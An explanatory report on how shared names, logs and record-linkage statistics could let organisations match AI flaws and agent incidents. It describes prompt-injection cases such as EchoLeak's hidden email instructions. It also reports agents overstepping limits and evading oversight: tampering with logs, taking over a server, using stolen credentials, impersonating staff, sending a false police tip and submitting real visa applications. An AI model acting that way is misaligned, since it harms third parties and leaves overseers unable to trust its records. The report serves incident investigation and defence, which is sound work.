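Flaws in the software around an AI model can have shared names, and many already do. Flaws in a model's own behaviour mostly don't, because people disagree about what counts as one flaw. Cybersecurity formats such as STIX help victims discover that they were hit by the same attacker. Shared names for flaws would also reveal when victims have the same weakness, even if different attackers exploited it or there was no attacker.

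### How a CVE number works

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a public name for one security flaw in a particular software product. For example, CVE-2024-3303 is a flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code. An attacker could exploit it through prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion. The record, reproduced on CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page, lists three ranges of affected versions, so a company can check whether its copy needs an update.

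Suppose a bank and a university both lose data through the same software flaw. The bank reports a chatbot fault and the university reports a privacy breach. If both reports include the flaw's identifying number, software can connect them without comparing the descriptions. The match shows that the losses had the same cause, but the attackers may have been different. Each victim must also have checked its logs to confirm that the flaw was used, because an organisation can run a vulnerable version and lose data in some other way.

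A CWE number, by contrast, identifies a type of weakness. *VulReaD* (2026) describes the CWE list as a hierarchy of recurring causes, such as failing to check input. The GitLab flaw belongs to CWE-1427, which covers prompts built so that a language model can't distinguish a user's text from the developer's instructions. Many unrelated products could have that weakness, so two reports with the same CWE number may have nothing else in common.

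MITRE maintains the CVE system, but other organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, also assign numbers to flaws. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, each authority states which flaws it covers, and authorities of last resort have broader scopes. Many authorities are suppliers that number flaws in their own products. Dividing flaws this way is meant to stop two authorities from numbering the same one. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* applies this division to AI companies that find flaws in other people's software. An AI company may not number a flaw if the supplier is an authority. If no authority covers the supplier, the AI company can publish a number after 72 hours, provided nobody else has.

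The CVE system is under strain. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) quotes a forecast of 70,135 new CVEs in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. The CVE Program's (2026) notes from a July forum record complaints about duplicate reports, inconsistent product names and abandoned projects with no obvious authority to number their flaws.

Global CVE, or GCVE, removes the central control by letting each participating authority assign numbers independently. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, operates it. GCVE reserves authority number 0 for existing CVEs (*Global CVE Allocation System Announced*, 2025), so the GitLab flaw is also GCVE-0-2024-3303. The flaw database VulDB has authority number 100, so its entry VDB-305076 became GCVE-100-305076 (VulDB, *Global CVE Allocation System*). *GCVE* (Dulaunoy, 2026) describes shared practices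 that keep the authorities' records compatible and a signed directory of the authorities.

The prefixes prevent two flaws from getting the same name, but a flaw will still have two names if two authorities number it. Somebody then has to notice and record that the numbers are equivalent. This extra work may be acceptable for AI, since no single body has authority over developers, deployers and incident databases. ETSI made a similar choice when it based its directory of repositories on Global CVE.

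### What counts as one flaw in a model?

With ordinary software, an engineer can often point to the faulty code and to the version that fixed it. A model's flaw may be only a tendency. Suppose a hypothetical prompt causes three leaks in 200 attempts. At that rate, if the attempts are independent, someone who tries the prompt 50 times has about a 47% chance of seeing no leak, and would need about 200 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Two careful testers could therefore disagree about whether the flaw exists. A useful name would have to refer to a test, including the prompt, the number of attempts and the failure rate that counts as a flaw.

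Updates make this harder. If a new version still leaks in one attempt in a thousand, someone must decide whether the developer has fixed the flaw or only reduced it. Longpre and colleagues point out that users of hosted services often can't see which version they are using, and may be unable to reproduce a problem after a repair. Ranges of affected versions, like those in the GitLab record, would be of little use to them.

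The same prompt may also work on several developers' models. Separate names would make each developer's repairs easier to track but would hide the connection between the cases. For matching, it seems better to use one name and record a separate status for each model, even though the developers would then have to agree that they have the same problem.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against giving CVE numbers to most flaws in AI models. NVIDIA's two tests are whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and whether the flaw is specific enough to that model for a number to help users repair it. NVIDIA thinks flaws nearly always fail both tests. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model can try to trick it or copy it, so a CVE would only restate a known type of attack. NVIDIA allows a possible exception for a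 model that somebody has deliberately poisoned during training, because users can identify and remove the altered file.

The CVE Program has moved in the same direction, though not easily. Its AI working group surveyed members on which AI problems should receive a CVE number, and in January 2025 the CVE Program (2025) recorded "surprisingly mixed results". By October the group had drafted guidance for companies that release AI products. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) report the group's view that most problems arise in applications rather than in models.

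Under a policy it published in November 2025, OpenAI assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own products, but not to model behaviour such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) or invented facts. It also excludes misconfigurations and generally doesn't assign numbers to faults on its own servers.

If every company in the invented hotel case had such a policy, the leaks would probably never get a CVE number, whatever caused them. A model's tendency to request the wrong customer would count as behaviour, a fault in the cloud company's hosted lookup tool would be a server-side problem, and a careless permission setting would be a misconfiguration. Anthropic's four test incidents, which all involved a configuration error, would also be excluded. These exclusions make sense if a number is meant to tell customers to install an update. But a customer whose data leaked last week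 still needs a way to find the other affected customers, even if the supplier has already repaired its servers.

### The AI Vulnerability Database and MITRE ATLAS

The AI Vulnerability Database, or AVID, covers unintended failures as well as attacks. AVID's *Database* page distinguishes a report, which documents one occurrence with evidence, from a vulnerability, which is a recurring type of failure. The OECD's *AI Vulnerability Database* page gives the example of AVID-2022-V001, which is gender bias in an older language model, bert-base-uncased. Two reports support it, and they describe measurements of the bias in different contexts, with different data and methods. This structure suits matching because the vulnerability number links evidence that looks different.

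However, AVID has stopped assigning new vulnerability numbers. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar explains that the database added 277 reports when it relaunched with a focus on general-purpose AI, but no vulnerabilities, because the community hasn't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. This caution is probably right, since a badly defined vulnerability could merge unrelated failures. But it means AVID now numbers individual reports and not the flaws that might connect them. Some of the new reports already have shared names because AVID imported them from the CVE list.

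Two companies can use a technique name from MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems, to show that they faced the same kind of attack, but not that they have the same flaw. AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* notes that ATLAS concerns intentional attacks, so the hotel's leak, which began with an ordinary question, would have no technique name. AVID lets users label its records with ATLAS techniques, which helps them find possible matches to compare.

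Broad categories can also group AI flaws badly. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026), a study of security flaws in AI applications, found that CWE sometimes groups flaws that need different repairs and sometimes separates similar ones. For example, CWE-863, incorrect authorisation, covers both software that skips a required check by a model and software that accepts a model's verdict where a human should have decided. Failing to check the type of a model's answer and failing to check that its probabilities add up to one have different CWE numbers, although both are failures to validate the model's response. The study therefore sorted flaws by how the software failed and kept the CWE numbers as extra labels.

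### From a standard report to FLARE-AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) focuses on getting flaw reports to everyone who needs them. It recommends three practices from software security: standard flaw reports from outside evaluators, disclosure programmes at AI developers, and legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith. Longpre and Appel explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that flaws are often "transferable", meaning that a weakness in one system is likely to exist in similar ones. A researcher who tells only one developer therefore leaves the others exposed.

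The proposed report would identify the system, the time, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and any policy it violates. For a flaw in a model's outputs, it would also state how often the bad output occurs, which partly addresses the problem with tendencies. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to the affected companies. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that sharing a transferable flaw before developers have repaired it can increase the danger, and that nobody has a complete list of the products that use each model. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found no channel for receiving flaw reports at 36% of the 264 AI vendors it examined.

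FLARE-AI, from June 2026, implements much of this proposal as working software. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, security agencies and public databases, and identified five problems. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Eight of the 12 systems had some process for coordinating with other organisations, but only three allowed anonymous reports.

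| Problem | What the survey found | FLARE-AI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a channel | Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels | A directory of 15 reporting systems |
| Unclear scope | Systems accept different kinds of problem and classify them differently | Accepts flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents |
| Missing details | Most forms lack separate fields for the version and how the user reached the model | Six required fields, with up to 30 in the longest version |
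| Poor coordination | Researchers had to complete several overlapping forms | One report that can go to several recipients |
| Evidence that is illegal to possess | Few systems had guidance on child sexual abuse material | Stops the report and directs the reporter to specialist authorities |

Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academic researchers and nine people from AI developers. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. Reporters wanted a short form, while recipients wanted more detail. The team added an "unknown" option for people who couldn't identify the model. This helps matching, because a guessed model name can connect a report to the wrong incidents. Vulnerability coordinators asked for a field showing whether the reporter had already told anyone else. This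 would help to catch duplicates, but the paper doesn't list it among the main design changes.

The form branches after three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine whether the report is for an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. Questions about an attacker's methods appear only if malicious use is plausible.

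This keeps the form short, but two victims of the same flaw could choose different branches. The hotel chain might answer that nobody could misuse the flaw, because an honest guest triggered the leak. The insurer might realise that a fraudster could ask the same question. Recipients would therefore be unwise to reject a match only because the report types differ.

When the reporter finishes, FLARE-AI produces a file in JSON-LD, a form of JSON that links fields to shared definitions. If the report names a model, FLARE-AI suggests sending it to the model's developer and to relevant security coordinators and incident databases. The reporter chooses the recipients, and FLARE-AI sends the report by email or directly to their systems. It can convert the report to the formats used by AVID, the CVE system and others. Developers can receive the full technical details while incident databases get only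 the public information.

Each report has its own identifier, so recipients can recognise copies of it if they keep the identifier when they convert the file. But because the identifier is for the report rather than the flaw, the hotel chain and the insurer will get different identifiers if they each report the same flaw, and somebody will have to compare the contents of the two reports. Optional fields for reproduction steps and session identifiers could help with that comparison.

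The paper's sample report shows how structured fields can mislead. Its description lists two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, but its system field lists only GPT-3.5-Turbo. The report also groups ChatGPT, the programming interface and a testing site together, although developers had asked for reports to distinguish between ways of accessing a model. The report is only an illustration, but software that searched the system field for ada or babbage would not find it.

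Adoption is at an early stage. Longpre and colleagues offer a public demo and say that several organisations have committed to connecting their systems, but they give no figures for reports sent or flaws repaired. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up the response. They also leave for future work flaws that spread through fine-tuned models (existing models trained further), shared training data or connected services. Many of the causes two companies could unknowingly share are of this kind.

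### Does software disclosure fit AI?

*Mind the Gap*, a position paper by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues with data from June 2025, argues that adapting existing processes to AI security reporting "is doomed to fail". Companies often keep their models and data secret, so outsiders can't inspect a flaw as they could inspect code. Many weaknesses affect nearly every model, and attackers can vary their inputs almost without limit. There may be no reliable fix, and so no reason to delay publishing until one is ready. The cause may lie in training data, a reused model or ordinary code, and may be impossible to find. The same error can also matter much more in one product than in another, for instance when a vision system confuses red and green in a car rather than at a supermarket checkout. A thief can steal a model by copying its file or by querying it repeatedly, and a report labelled only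 "model stolen" doesn't show which happened.

Bieringer and colleagues recommend recording which known weaknesses attackers actually exploit, and sharing harmful inputs in batches. If a company can't reveal its model, it could reproduce the flaw on a public one. This would especially help with naming, because other companies could run the same test on their own systems. The researchers admit that this approach works only if the company has identified the cause correctly.

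NVIDIA's article starts from a similar observation but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that if most attacks work on all models, developers should control what the surrounding application allows and number the flaws in that application. The GitLab case supports this, since the flaw has a number and a list of affected versions even though prompt injection remains a general problem. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* describes a related view, that AI flaws need no special treatment as long as they lead to a familiar kind of breach, such as an attacker running code on a company's servers. Neither argument helps much with a hosted model that sometimes requests the wrong customer's record.

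The argument from the number of attacks is weaker. A CVE number identifies a flaw, so a million attacks through the GitLab flaw would need only one number. If attackers can reword a prompt endlessly, the name should cover the weakness all the versions exploit. Bieringer and colleagues also describe software disclosure as tidier than it is, judging by the complaints at the CVE forum in 2026.

FLARE-AI is some evidence that adaptation can work. It borrows heavily from software disclosure and adds fields for AI. McGregor and Paeth, who co-wrote the position paper, contributed to it. But it can't settle the argument until there are results from regular use.

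Bieringer and colleagues want an independent body to receive reports and verify that a flaw reproduced on a public model matches the original. They doubt that a national government should run it, citing the scare in April 2025 over US funding for MITRE's work on CVE. Global CVE announced its decentralised system that same week. A similar system could name AI flaws without everyone agreeing on one authority, but somebody would still have to test whether two names refer to the same flaw.

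## What records must each organisation keep for a match to be proved?

Proving a match takes two records that different organisations made independently, a detail in both that is too specific to be a coincidence, and good reason to believe that nobody has altered either record since. A shared CVE number, which identifies a publicly known software flaw, is not enough. EchoLeak, for example, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. To prove that attackers had used it against both of them, two companies would each need to keep the email and a record of what Copilot did after reading it, as well as the CVE number.

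### Eight kinds of record

Eight kinds of evidence are useful for an incident like the invented hotel leak. The agent trace may contain several of the others, but each has its own row because other organisations often hold separate copies.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Developer; the deployer knows which settings it chose | Shared causes |
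| System prompt | Deployer; the developer too, if it keeps inputs | Shared causes |
| Agent trace | Whoever runs the agent | Duplicates, linked reports and shared causes |
| Tool calls | Deployer, for the request; tool provider, for the request and the answer | Linked reports and shared causes |
| Identities and credentials | Deployer, which issues them; any service where the agent used them | Linked reports |
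| Permissions | Deployer; cloud and tool provider | Shared causes |
| Human approvals | Deployer | Shared causes |
| Synchronised times | Everyone | Duplicates and linked reports |

Tool calls are the best place to link two organisations' records, because both sides record them. Suppose the hotel chain's trace shows that its agent requested booking 4471 and received booking 4417. If the cloud company's log also shows a request for 4471, the lookup tool returned the wrong row. If it shows a request for 4417, something changed the number before it reached the tool, perhaps the scaffolding, the software that passes requests between a model and its tools. Without the cloud company's log, the hotel chain couldn't tell a faulty tool from faulty scaffolding.

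If the companies have no request number in common, they have to find the lookup by its time, and the number of possible matches depends on how closely their clocks agree. If the hotel chain's agents make 20 lookups a second and the clocks may differ by up to five seconds in either direction, about 200 lookups could be the right one. If the clocks agree to within a twentieth of a second, only about two could be.

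Agents seldom act under their own names. They use API keys (passwords for software), service accounts and delegation tokens, which pass on somebody else's authority. Saul (2026), who heads the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers respond to incidents, advises organisations to catalogue these identities before an incident. Without a catalogue, the cloud company might report that account 113 had read a guest's record, and nobody at the hotel chain would know that account 113 was its own agent. If a credential is long and random, the log can contain its hash instead of the credential itself. The hash is enough to show whether two companies saw the same credential, and logging it avoids creating another copy that someone could steal.

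The other records matter mostly for finding shared causes. A deployer may request a model by a general name and let the developer choose the version, so the exact version may appear only in the developer's records. An investigator who compares only model versions can still miss the cause. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up claims of white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.

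Permissions show what an agent could have done, including actions it didn't take. They change, so the deployer should save the set in force at the time of the incident. A record of a human approval should include what the person saw on the screen. If the hotel's manager approved "send reply" without seeing the address in the reply, the approval is weak evidence about the manager's judgement and stronger evidence of a flaw in the screen, which the insurer may also be using.

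### The incident-analysis framework

Ezell and colleagues designed their framework to find the causes of agent incidents. They follow aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes instead of stopping at the last mistake.

System factors are the properties of an agent that stay the same between uses: its training data and feedback, training methods, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to one use and include the task, the available tools and the information the agent came across. Cognitive errors are the visible failures that result, and the framework sorts them by whether the agent went wrong in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. Ezell and colleagues stress that the term "cognitive errors" describes an agent's outputs and behaviour, and doesn't imply a humanlike mind.

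In the hotel's case, a system prompt that never mentioned checking names would be a system factor, and a tool that returned the wrong row would be a contextual factor. The agent's failure to notice that the name didn't match would be an error of observation. All three could occur together, so the hotel's leak and the insurer's could share one cause and differ in the others.

The framework also lists which information helps test for each kind of factor. Information about tools helps only with contextual factors, and change logs, which list what a developer changed between versions, help only with system factors. The model's reasoning, its actions, and the times and identifiers attached to them help with all three kinds of factor. An organisation that can't save everything should probably save these first.

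When Ezell and colleagues applied the framework to EchoLeak, they could explain only part of the incident from public information. Copilot's scaffolding had caught neither the malicious email nor the harmful output. But the model might have mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request, or it might have recognised them and complied anyway. Investigators would need the logs and the model's reasoning to decide between these explanations and to judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate.

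The framework separates what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep and show to investigators on request. The report would include the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings, and the name, version and capabilities of each tool. The company would keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, the change logs, and records of how the agent gained access to each tool and of the tool's state before, during and after use. This division suits investigating a single incident better than matching reports, because timestamps and session identifiers stay with the company. Two reports could follow the recommendations exactly and still have no detail in common to link them, so a few of those identifiers should go in the report itself.

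A model's written reasoning can expose a false assumption or an explicit plan to cheat, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its output. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. The reasoning can help investigators decide where to look, but the tool provider's log is better evidence of what the agent did.

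### What SAFE, GovAI and the US agencies ask for

Three proposals from the second half of 2026 deal with these records. Companies including Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face wrote one of them, a draft plan for a confidential exchange called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would preserve prompts, agent traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials, according to Axios's *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*. This covers most of the eight kinds of record, but Axios's summary doesn't mention model versions, human approvals or clocks. However, SAFE's reviews would extend to human operations and supply chains, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), and reviewers could hardly examine those without knowing who approved what and which version was running.

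Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the harness, another name for scaffolding, to an aircraft's flight recorder because it can observe everything the agent does. The comparison is useful but overstates the harness's reliability. Unlike a flight recorder, which is a sealed box that the crew can't edit, a harness is software on the operator's own computers, and an agent may be able to access it. It also records only one side of each tool call.

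*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends, among seven measures, that governments legally require more reliable attribution of agents and specify what data frontier developers must preserve. Specifying the data is important because a general duty to keep adequate records would let each company choose different data to keep. The developer might save prompts without request numbers while the cloud company saved request numbers without times, and nobody could connect the two sets of records.

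The third set comes from the US government, which now calls AI "super intelligence". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) lists ten voluntary practices, the fifth of which is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) summarises the demands as preserving evidence, reconstructing what agents did, keeping tamper-resistant logs, analysing root causes and strengthening controls before the systems resume work.

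The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator set. An action doesn't count as the primary cause of a control incident if an outside attacker prompted it, for instance through hidden instructions in a web page. An affected party often can't tell the difference. Only OpenAI could read the instructions that determined whether Hugging Face had suffered a control incident or an ordinary attack with AI tools. An organisation therefore needs the agent's complete inputs even to classify the incident correctly.

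Some of the practices would also produce useful evidence. For example, the agencies advise operators to send an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway, which creates a second log outside the agent's own software. NSA (2026) gives unsanctioned network activity, the movement of sensitive data and break-ins as examples of control incidents, and a gateway could record all of these if the traffic passed through it. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure, meaning computers that an operator sets up for one job and then discards. This stops agents from leaving each other messages, but discarding a computer also destroys its logs unless the operator copies them elsewhere first.

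The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, though it may also apply to deployers. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Under the guidance, operators should coordinate with affected parties and create channels for receiving their reports. But an organisation like Services Australia, which ran the Medicare portal, also needs to know which of its own records to save, and the agencies didn't write the guidance for it.

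### Showing that nobody changed the record

In OpenAI's tests, some agents tried to tamper with logs. People also have motives to tamper with them, since a log may show that an employee ignored a warning. Organisations that want to rely on each other's records therefore need a way to detect changes to them.

A hash can reveal whether a file has changed, but a company that edits a file can simply compute a new hash. A hash chain makes this harder. The logging software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash together:

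hash of entry 3 = H(hash of entry 2, entry 3)

Here H is the hashing function. If somebody edits entry 3, its hash changes, and so does the hash of every later entry. Somebody who controls the whole log could still recompute all of them, so the software has to send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. If the hotel chain sends it to an auditor every hour, the auditor can detect any later change to entries written before the last delivery, but entries written since then remain unprotected. The auditor needs only the hashes, so the guests' conversations stay with the hotel chain.

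The cloud company adds a digital signature to its log using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the log came from the company and hasn't changed since it was signed. But if an agent can write a false entry before the software signs the log, the signature will still be valid, so the logging software has to run somewhere the agent can't reach.

Chain of custody covers what happens to evidence after collection. Whoever copies a log should record the source, the time, the method and the copy's hash, and add an entry each time the copy passes to someone else. When OpenAI's responders shut down the server that agents had taken over in July 2026, they preserved its storage. A hash taken then would let a later investigator confirm that the copy was the one the responders made, but it wouldn't show what the agents had already deleted.

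US federal agencies already follow similar rules for ordinary computer logs. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office, requires them to give logs to CISA and the FBI on request after a known or suspected break-in, as far as the law allows. Under an earlier OMB memorandum, agencies had to meet a time standard and protect and validate log information to earn even a "basic" rating. AI developers and deployers could copy much of this without waiting for a standard specific to AI agents.

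### How long to keep records

When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. That would have been long enough for the Hugging Face break-in, but too short for the Medicare break-in, which the agency learned of after 84 days, and for Anthropic's incident from January 2026, which staff found in August. Hoefer describes another case in which an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October.

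Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that a company can extend if an investigation begins, with longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. This is sensible for full transcripts, which are expensive to store and full of personal data. The details that connect two organisations' records are much smaller. If a company stores 200 bytes for each tool call, covering the time, request number, account, model version and a hash of the full entry, a million calls a day would take up 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory card. The company could keep this index for a year, which would cover all the delays above with some margin, and delete most transcripts after a month or two.

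The index alone wouldn't explain an incident, so organisations also need a way to stop each other from deleting the full records. If the hotel chain discovers its leak on day 20, it should be able to send the developer and the cloud company the relevant times and request numbers and ask them to keep the matching records. This works only if their contracts require them to comply, because a supplier may have promised its customers that it would delete the data.

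CISA judges federal logs by whether an agency can use them to catch an attack and reconstruct it afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. Companies could test matching the same way before an incident. The hotel chain could pick a random lookup from the previous month and ask the cloud company to find it. If the two companies can't match a harmless lookup while cooperating, they are unlikely to match a leak.

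### Why a rerun is a poor substitute

When the logs are gone, running the agent again often won't reproduce what it did, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The temperature setting controls how much the choice varies, and a number called a seed determines the sequence of random choices. Even with both saved, small differences in hardware, or in how a server groups its requests, can change the rounding in a calculation and make the model choose a different word when two are almost equally likely.

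Small differences add up when an agent takes many steps. Suppose a task takes 40 steps and the agent has a 95% chance of repeating its earlier choice at each one. If the steps are independent, it has about a 13% chance of repeating the whole sequence. The agent's surroundings will also have changed. For example, a web page may have new text, a guest may have checked out, or a password may no longer work. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend giving investigators the complete inputs and access to the model version and runtime environment used in the incident.

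Investigators can rerun the system more safely by replaying its tools' recorded responses instead of contacting live services, which also avoids repeating the harm. But this requires the logs that the rerun was meant to replace. If the new run makes different requests, there will also be no recorded responses to them.

Reruns are still useful for testing explanations. A few leaks in many reruns would show that the hotel's agent can fail in this way, but proving that it did so on Monday requires a record from that day.

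### Identifiers that an affected party can read

Organisations can't match their logs until they have found each other. To make this easier, an agent could present an identifier whenever it contacted an outside service, giving its operator's contact address and a number for the run. Hugging Face could then have sent the run number to OpenAI on the day it found the intrusion, and OpenAI could have looked it up. The number could be meaningless to everyone except the operator, so the affected party wouldn't learn who the agent's user was.

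A plain-text identifier is easy to forge. Web browsers, for example, identify themselves to websites with a line of text that any program can set to any value. A signed identifier is much harder to forge because an impostor would need the operator's secret key. The signature also has to cover the specific request and its time, or someone could copy a genuine identifier and attach it to a different request.

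Signing doesn't help if the agent leaves the identifier out. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in used other people's credentials, and the agents that probed Epoch AI's website impersonated its staff. An operator can reduce the problem by adding the identifier at the monitored gateway, so that the agent can't omit it. Traffic that bypasses the gateway will still have no identifier, though, and in the most serious incidents the agent has often found another route. Investigators therefore can't treat a missing identifier as evidence that a human was responsible, or an unsigned one as evidence against the operator it names.

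Identifiers would help most with agents that make mistakes without trying to hide. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic disclosed the episode in October. If each application had carried a readable identifier, a clerk who wondered about the first few could have written to Anthropic in May and perhaps prevented the rest.

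### Open-weight models run locally

When somebody runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer receives no inputs, keeps no logs and can't search for an incident afterwards. In a Citizens and Technology Lab post summarising their memo on New York's law for frontier models, Matias and Zhang conclude that incident reporting should cover the whole deployment supply chain. They consider the risk urgent. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running locally could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads from device to device.

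How much evidence survives depends on who runs the model, but a willing operator with good logs can support a match as well as a developer can. If the insurer moved its customer-service agent to an open-weight model on its own servers, it would hold the version, settings, system prompt and full trace. In some ways this is better than relying on a hosted model, because the hash of the model file would prove exactly which version was running, and an outside investigator could download the same file without asking the developer for access.

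A careless operator may have no logs at all, and a hostile one will delete them. Other organisations in the supply chain then hold the remaining evidence. The site that distributed the model has records of which accounts downloaded it, though a popular model has too many downloads for this to identify anyone. A cloud company that rented out the processors has records of which customer used them and when. Online services have records of the agent's requests. If the operator owned the computer and the agent contacted only its victims, the victims' logs may be the only evidence.

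Two victims could still compare their logs and show that they had probably faced the same intruder. They would have more trouble proving that the intruder was an AI agent, because a human can run automated tools at similar speed, or proving which model it used, because an operator can alter an open-weight model.

Makers of agent software could help by turning logging on by default and storing the log where the agent can't edit it. This would mostly help with careless operators, since a hostile one could turn logging off. Matias and Zhang also recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier, which would suit a small firm that has good records but no security team. They argue that transparency efforts will be unreliable because there are no standards for AI incidents. They overlook the OECD's and ETSI's reporting formats, but their claim is nearly true of the records behind a report.

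### A minimum set of records

The second column below shows the small index each organisation would keep for a year. The third lists the fuller records to save as soon as anyone suspects an incident.

| Organisation | Keep for a year | Preserve once anyone suspects an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Time, request number, customer account and exact model version for each request; change logs | Inputs, outputs, reasoning and settings, where it holds them |
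| Deployer, including anyone running an open-weight model | Time, session and request numbers, and agent account for each tool call; version or file hash of the model; changes to prompts and permissions; approvals | Full agent trace; system prompt; what approvers saw |
| Cloud and tool provider | Time, request number, account and tool version for each call | Full requests and answers; the tool's state at the time |
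| Affected organisation | Time, source address, account and any agent identifier for each access | Full access logs; copies of files and messages the agent left |
| Affected person | Nothing in advance | Messages, call times and any reference number |

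## How can one tell whether two reports share a cause?

Even complete logs from both incidents don't show how strongly a shared detail suggests a common cause. Two leaks involving the same model could have a common cause, or the model could simply be popular. Statistical methods can help investigators decide where to look. Record linkage estimates the chance that two reports describe the same event, and drug-safety monitoring searches thousands of reports for patterns that might come from a shared cause. To establish the cause, investigators have to reproduce the failure, trace it to a component that both systems used, or repair that component and see whether the failures stop.

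### How much each matching detail is worth

*A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) sets out a general method for deciding whether two records refer to the same person or event. The method uses two probabilities for each field: *m*, the chance that the field agrees when the records match, and *u*, the chance that it agrees when they don't. Mistakes and differences in wording keep *m* below 1, and coincidence keeps *u* above 0. Each field that agrees multiplies the odds of a match by *m*/*u*.

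Suppose an editor wants to know whether a new report describes the same leak as an older one. The numbers in this example are invented. The repository holds 10,000 older reports and the editor expects about one to match, so the odds for any given pair start at 1 to 10,000.

| Detail that agrees | *m* | *u* | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.17 |
| Same week | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 |
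| Same tool | 0.80 | 0.01 | 80 |
| Model, week and tool, if independent | | | 11,400 |
| Shared credential, alone | 0.90 | 0.000001 | 900,000 |

A match on model, week and tool raises the odds to 1.14 to 1, a probability of about 53%. The shared credential alone raises them to 90 to 1, or about 99%. The probability also depends on the size of the repository. With 100,000 older reports, the same three details would give only about 10%.

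A match on the model adds little evidence of a shared cause, because the same model appears in 30% of unrelated reports. A match on a model that appeared in one report in a thousand would multiply the odds of a shared cause by 950. Fellegi and Sunter made the same point about surnames, writing that "the rarer the name the larger the weight".

When two reports disagree on a field, the odds are multiplied by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*). For the model-name field, this is 0.05/0.70, which cuts the odds to a fourteenth. That reduction is much too large if companies use several names for one model, as OpenAI did with its research prototype in 2026. If reports of the same event gave the same model name only half the time, *m* would be 0.5 and a disagreement would cut the odds by less than a third. A field left blank or truthfully marked "unknown" does not change the odds.

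Fellegi and Sunter allow three decisions: link, non-link and possible link. Their rule minimises the number of possible links for chosen rates of false links and missed links. Their theorem doesn't use starting odds, but *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a review of the field, finds the method's results easier to interpret as match probabilities. Fellegi and Sunter also suggest choosing the error rates according to how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A 53% probability of a match is enough reason to ask the cloud company to preserve its logs, which takes almost no effort.

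### When the details overlap

Multiplying the factors assumes that the fields are independent, both among true matches and among unrelated pairs. This assumption often fails for AI products. If every company that buys the lookup tool runs it with the same model, two reports that name the tool will also name the same model, so agreement on the model adds no evidence. Without the model's factor, the probability falls from 53% to about 26%.

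The week and the tool can also be correlated. Suppose a bad update makes the tool leak at many firms at once, so that two reports of separate leaks from the tool have a 20% chance of falling in the same week. The probability that two matching reports describe the same leak is then only about 3.5%, and they more likely describe separate leaks with a shared cause.

Matching credentials can also be misleading. The figure of one in a million assumes that the key was secret. For a key left exposed on the internet, like some of those in the Hugging Face case, *u* might be one in a thousand, and the probability would drop from 99% to about 8%. A second key from the same exposed file would add very little evidence, because an intruder who found one would probably have found both.

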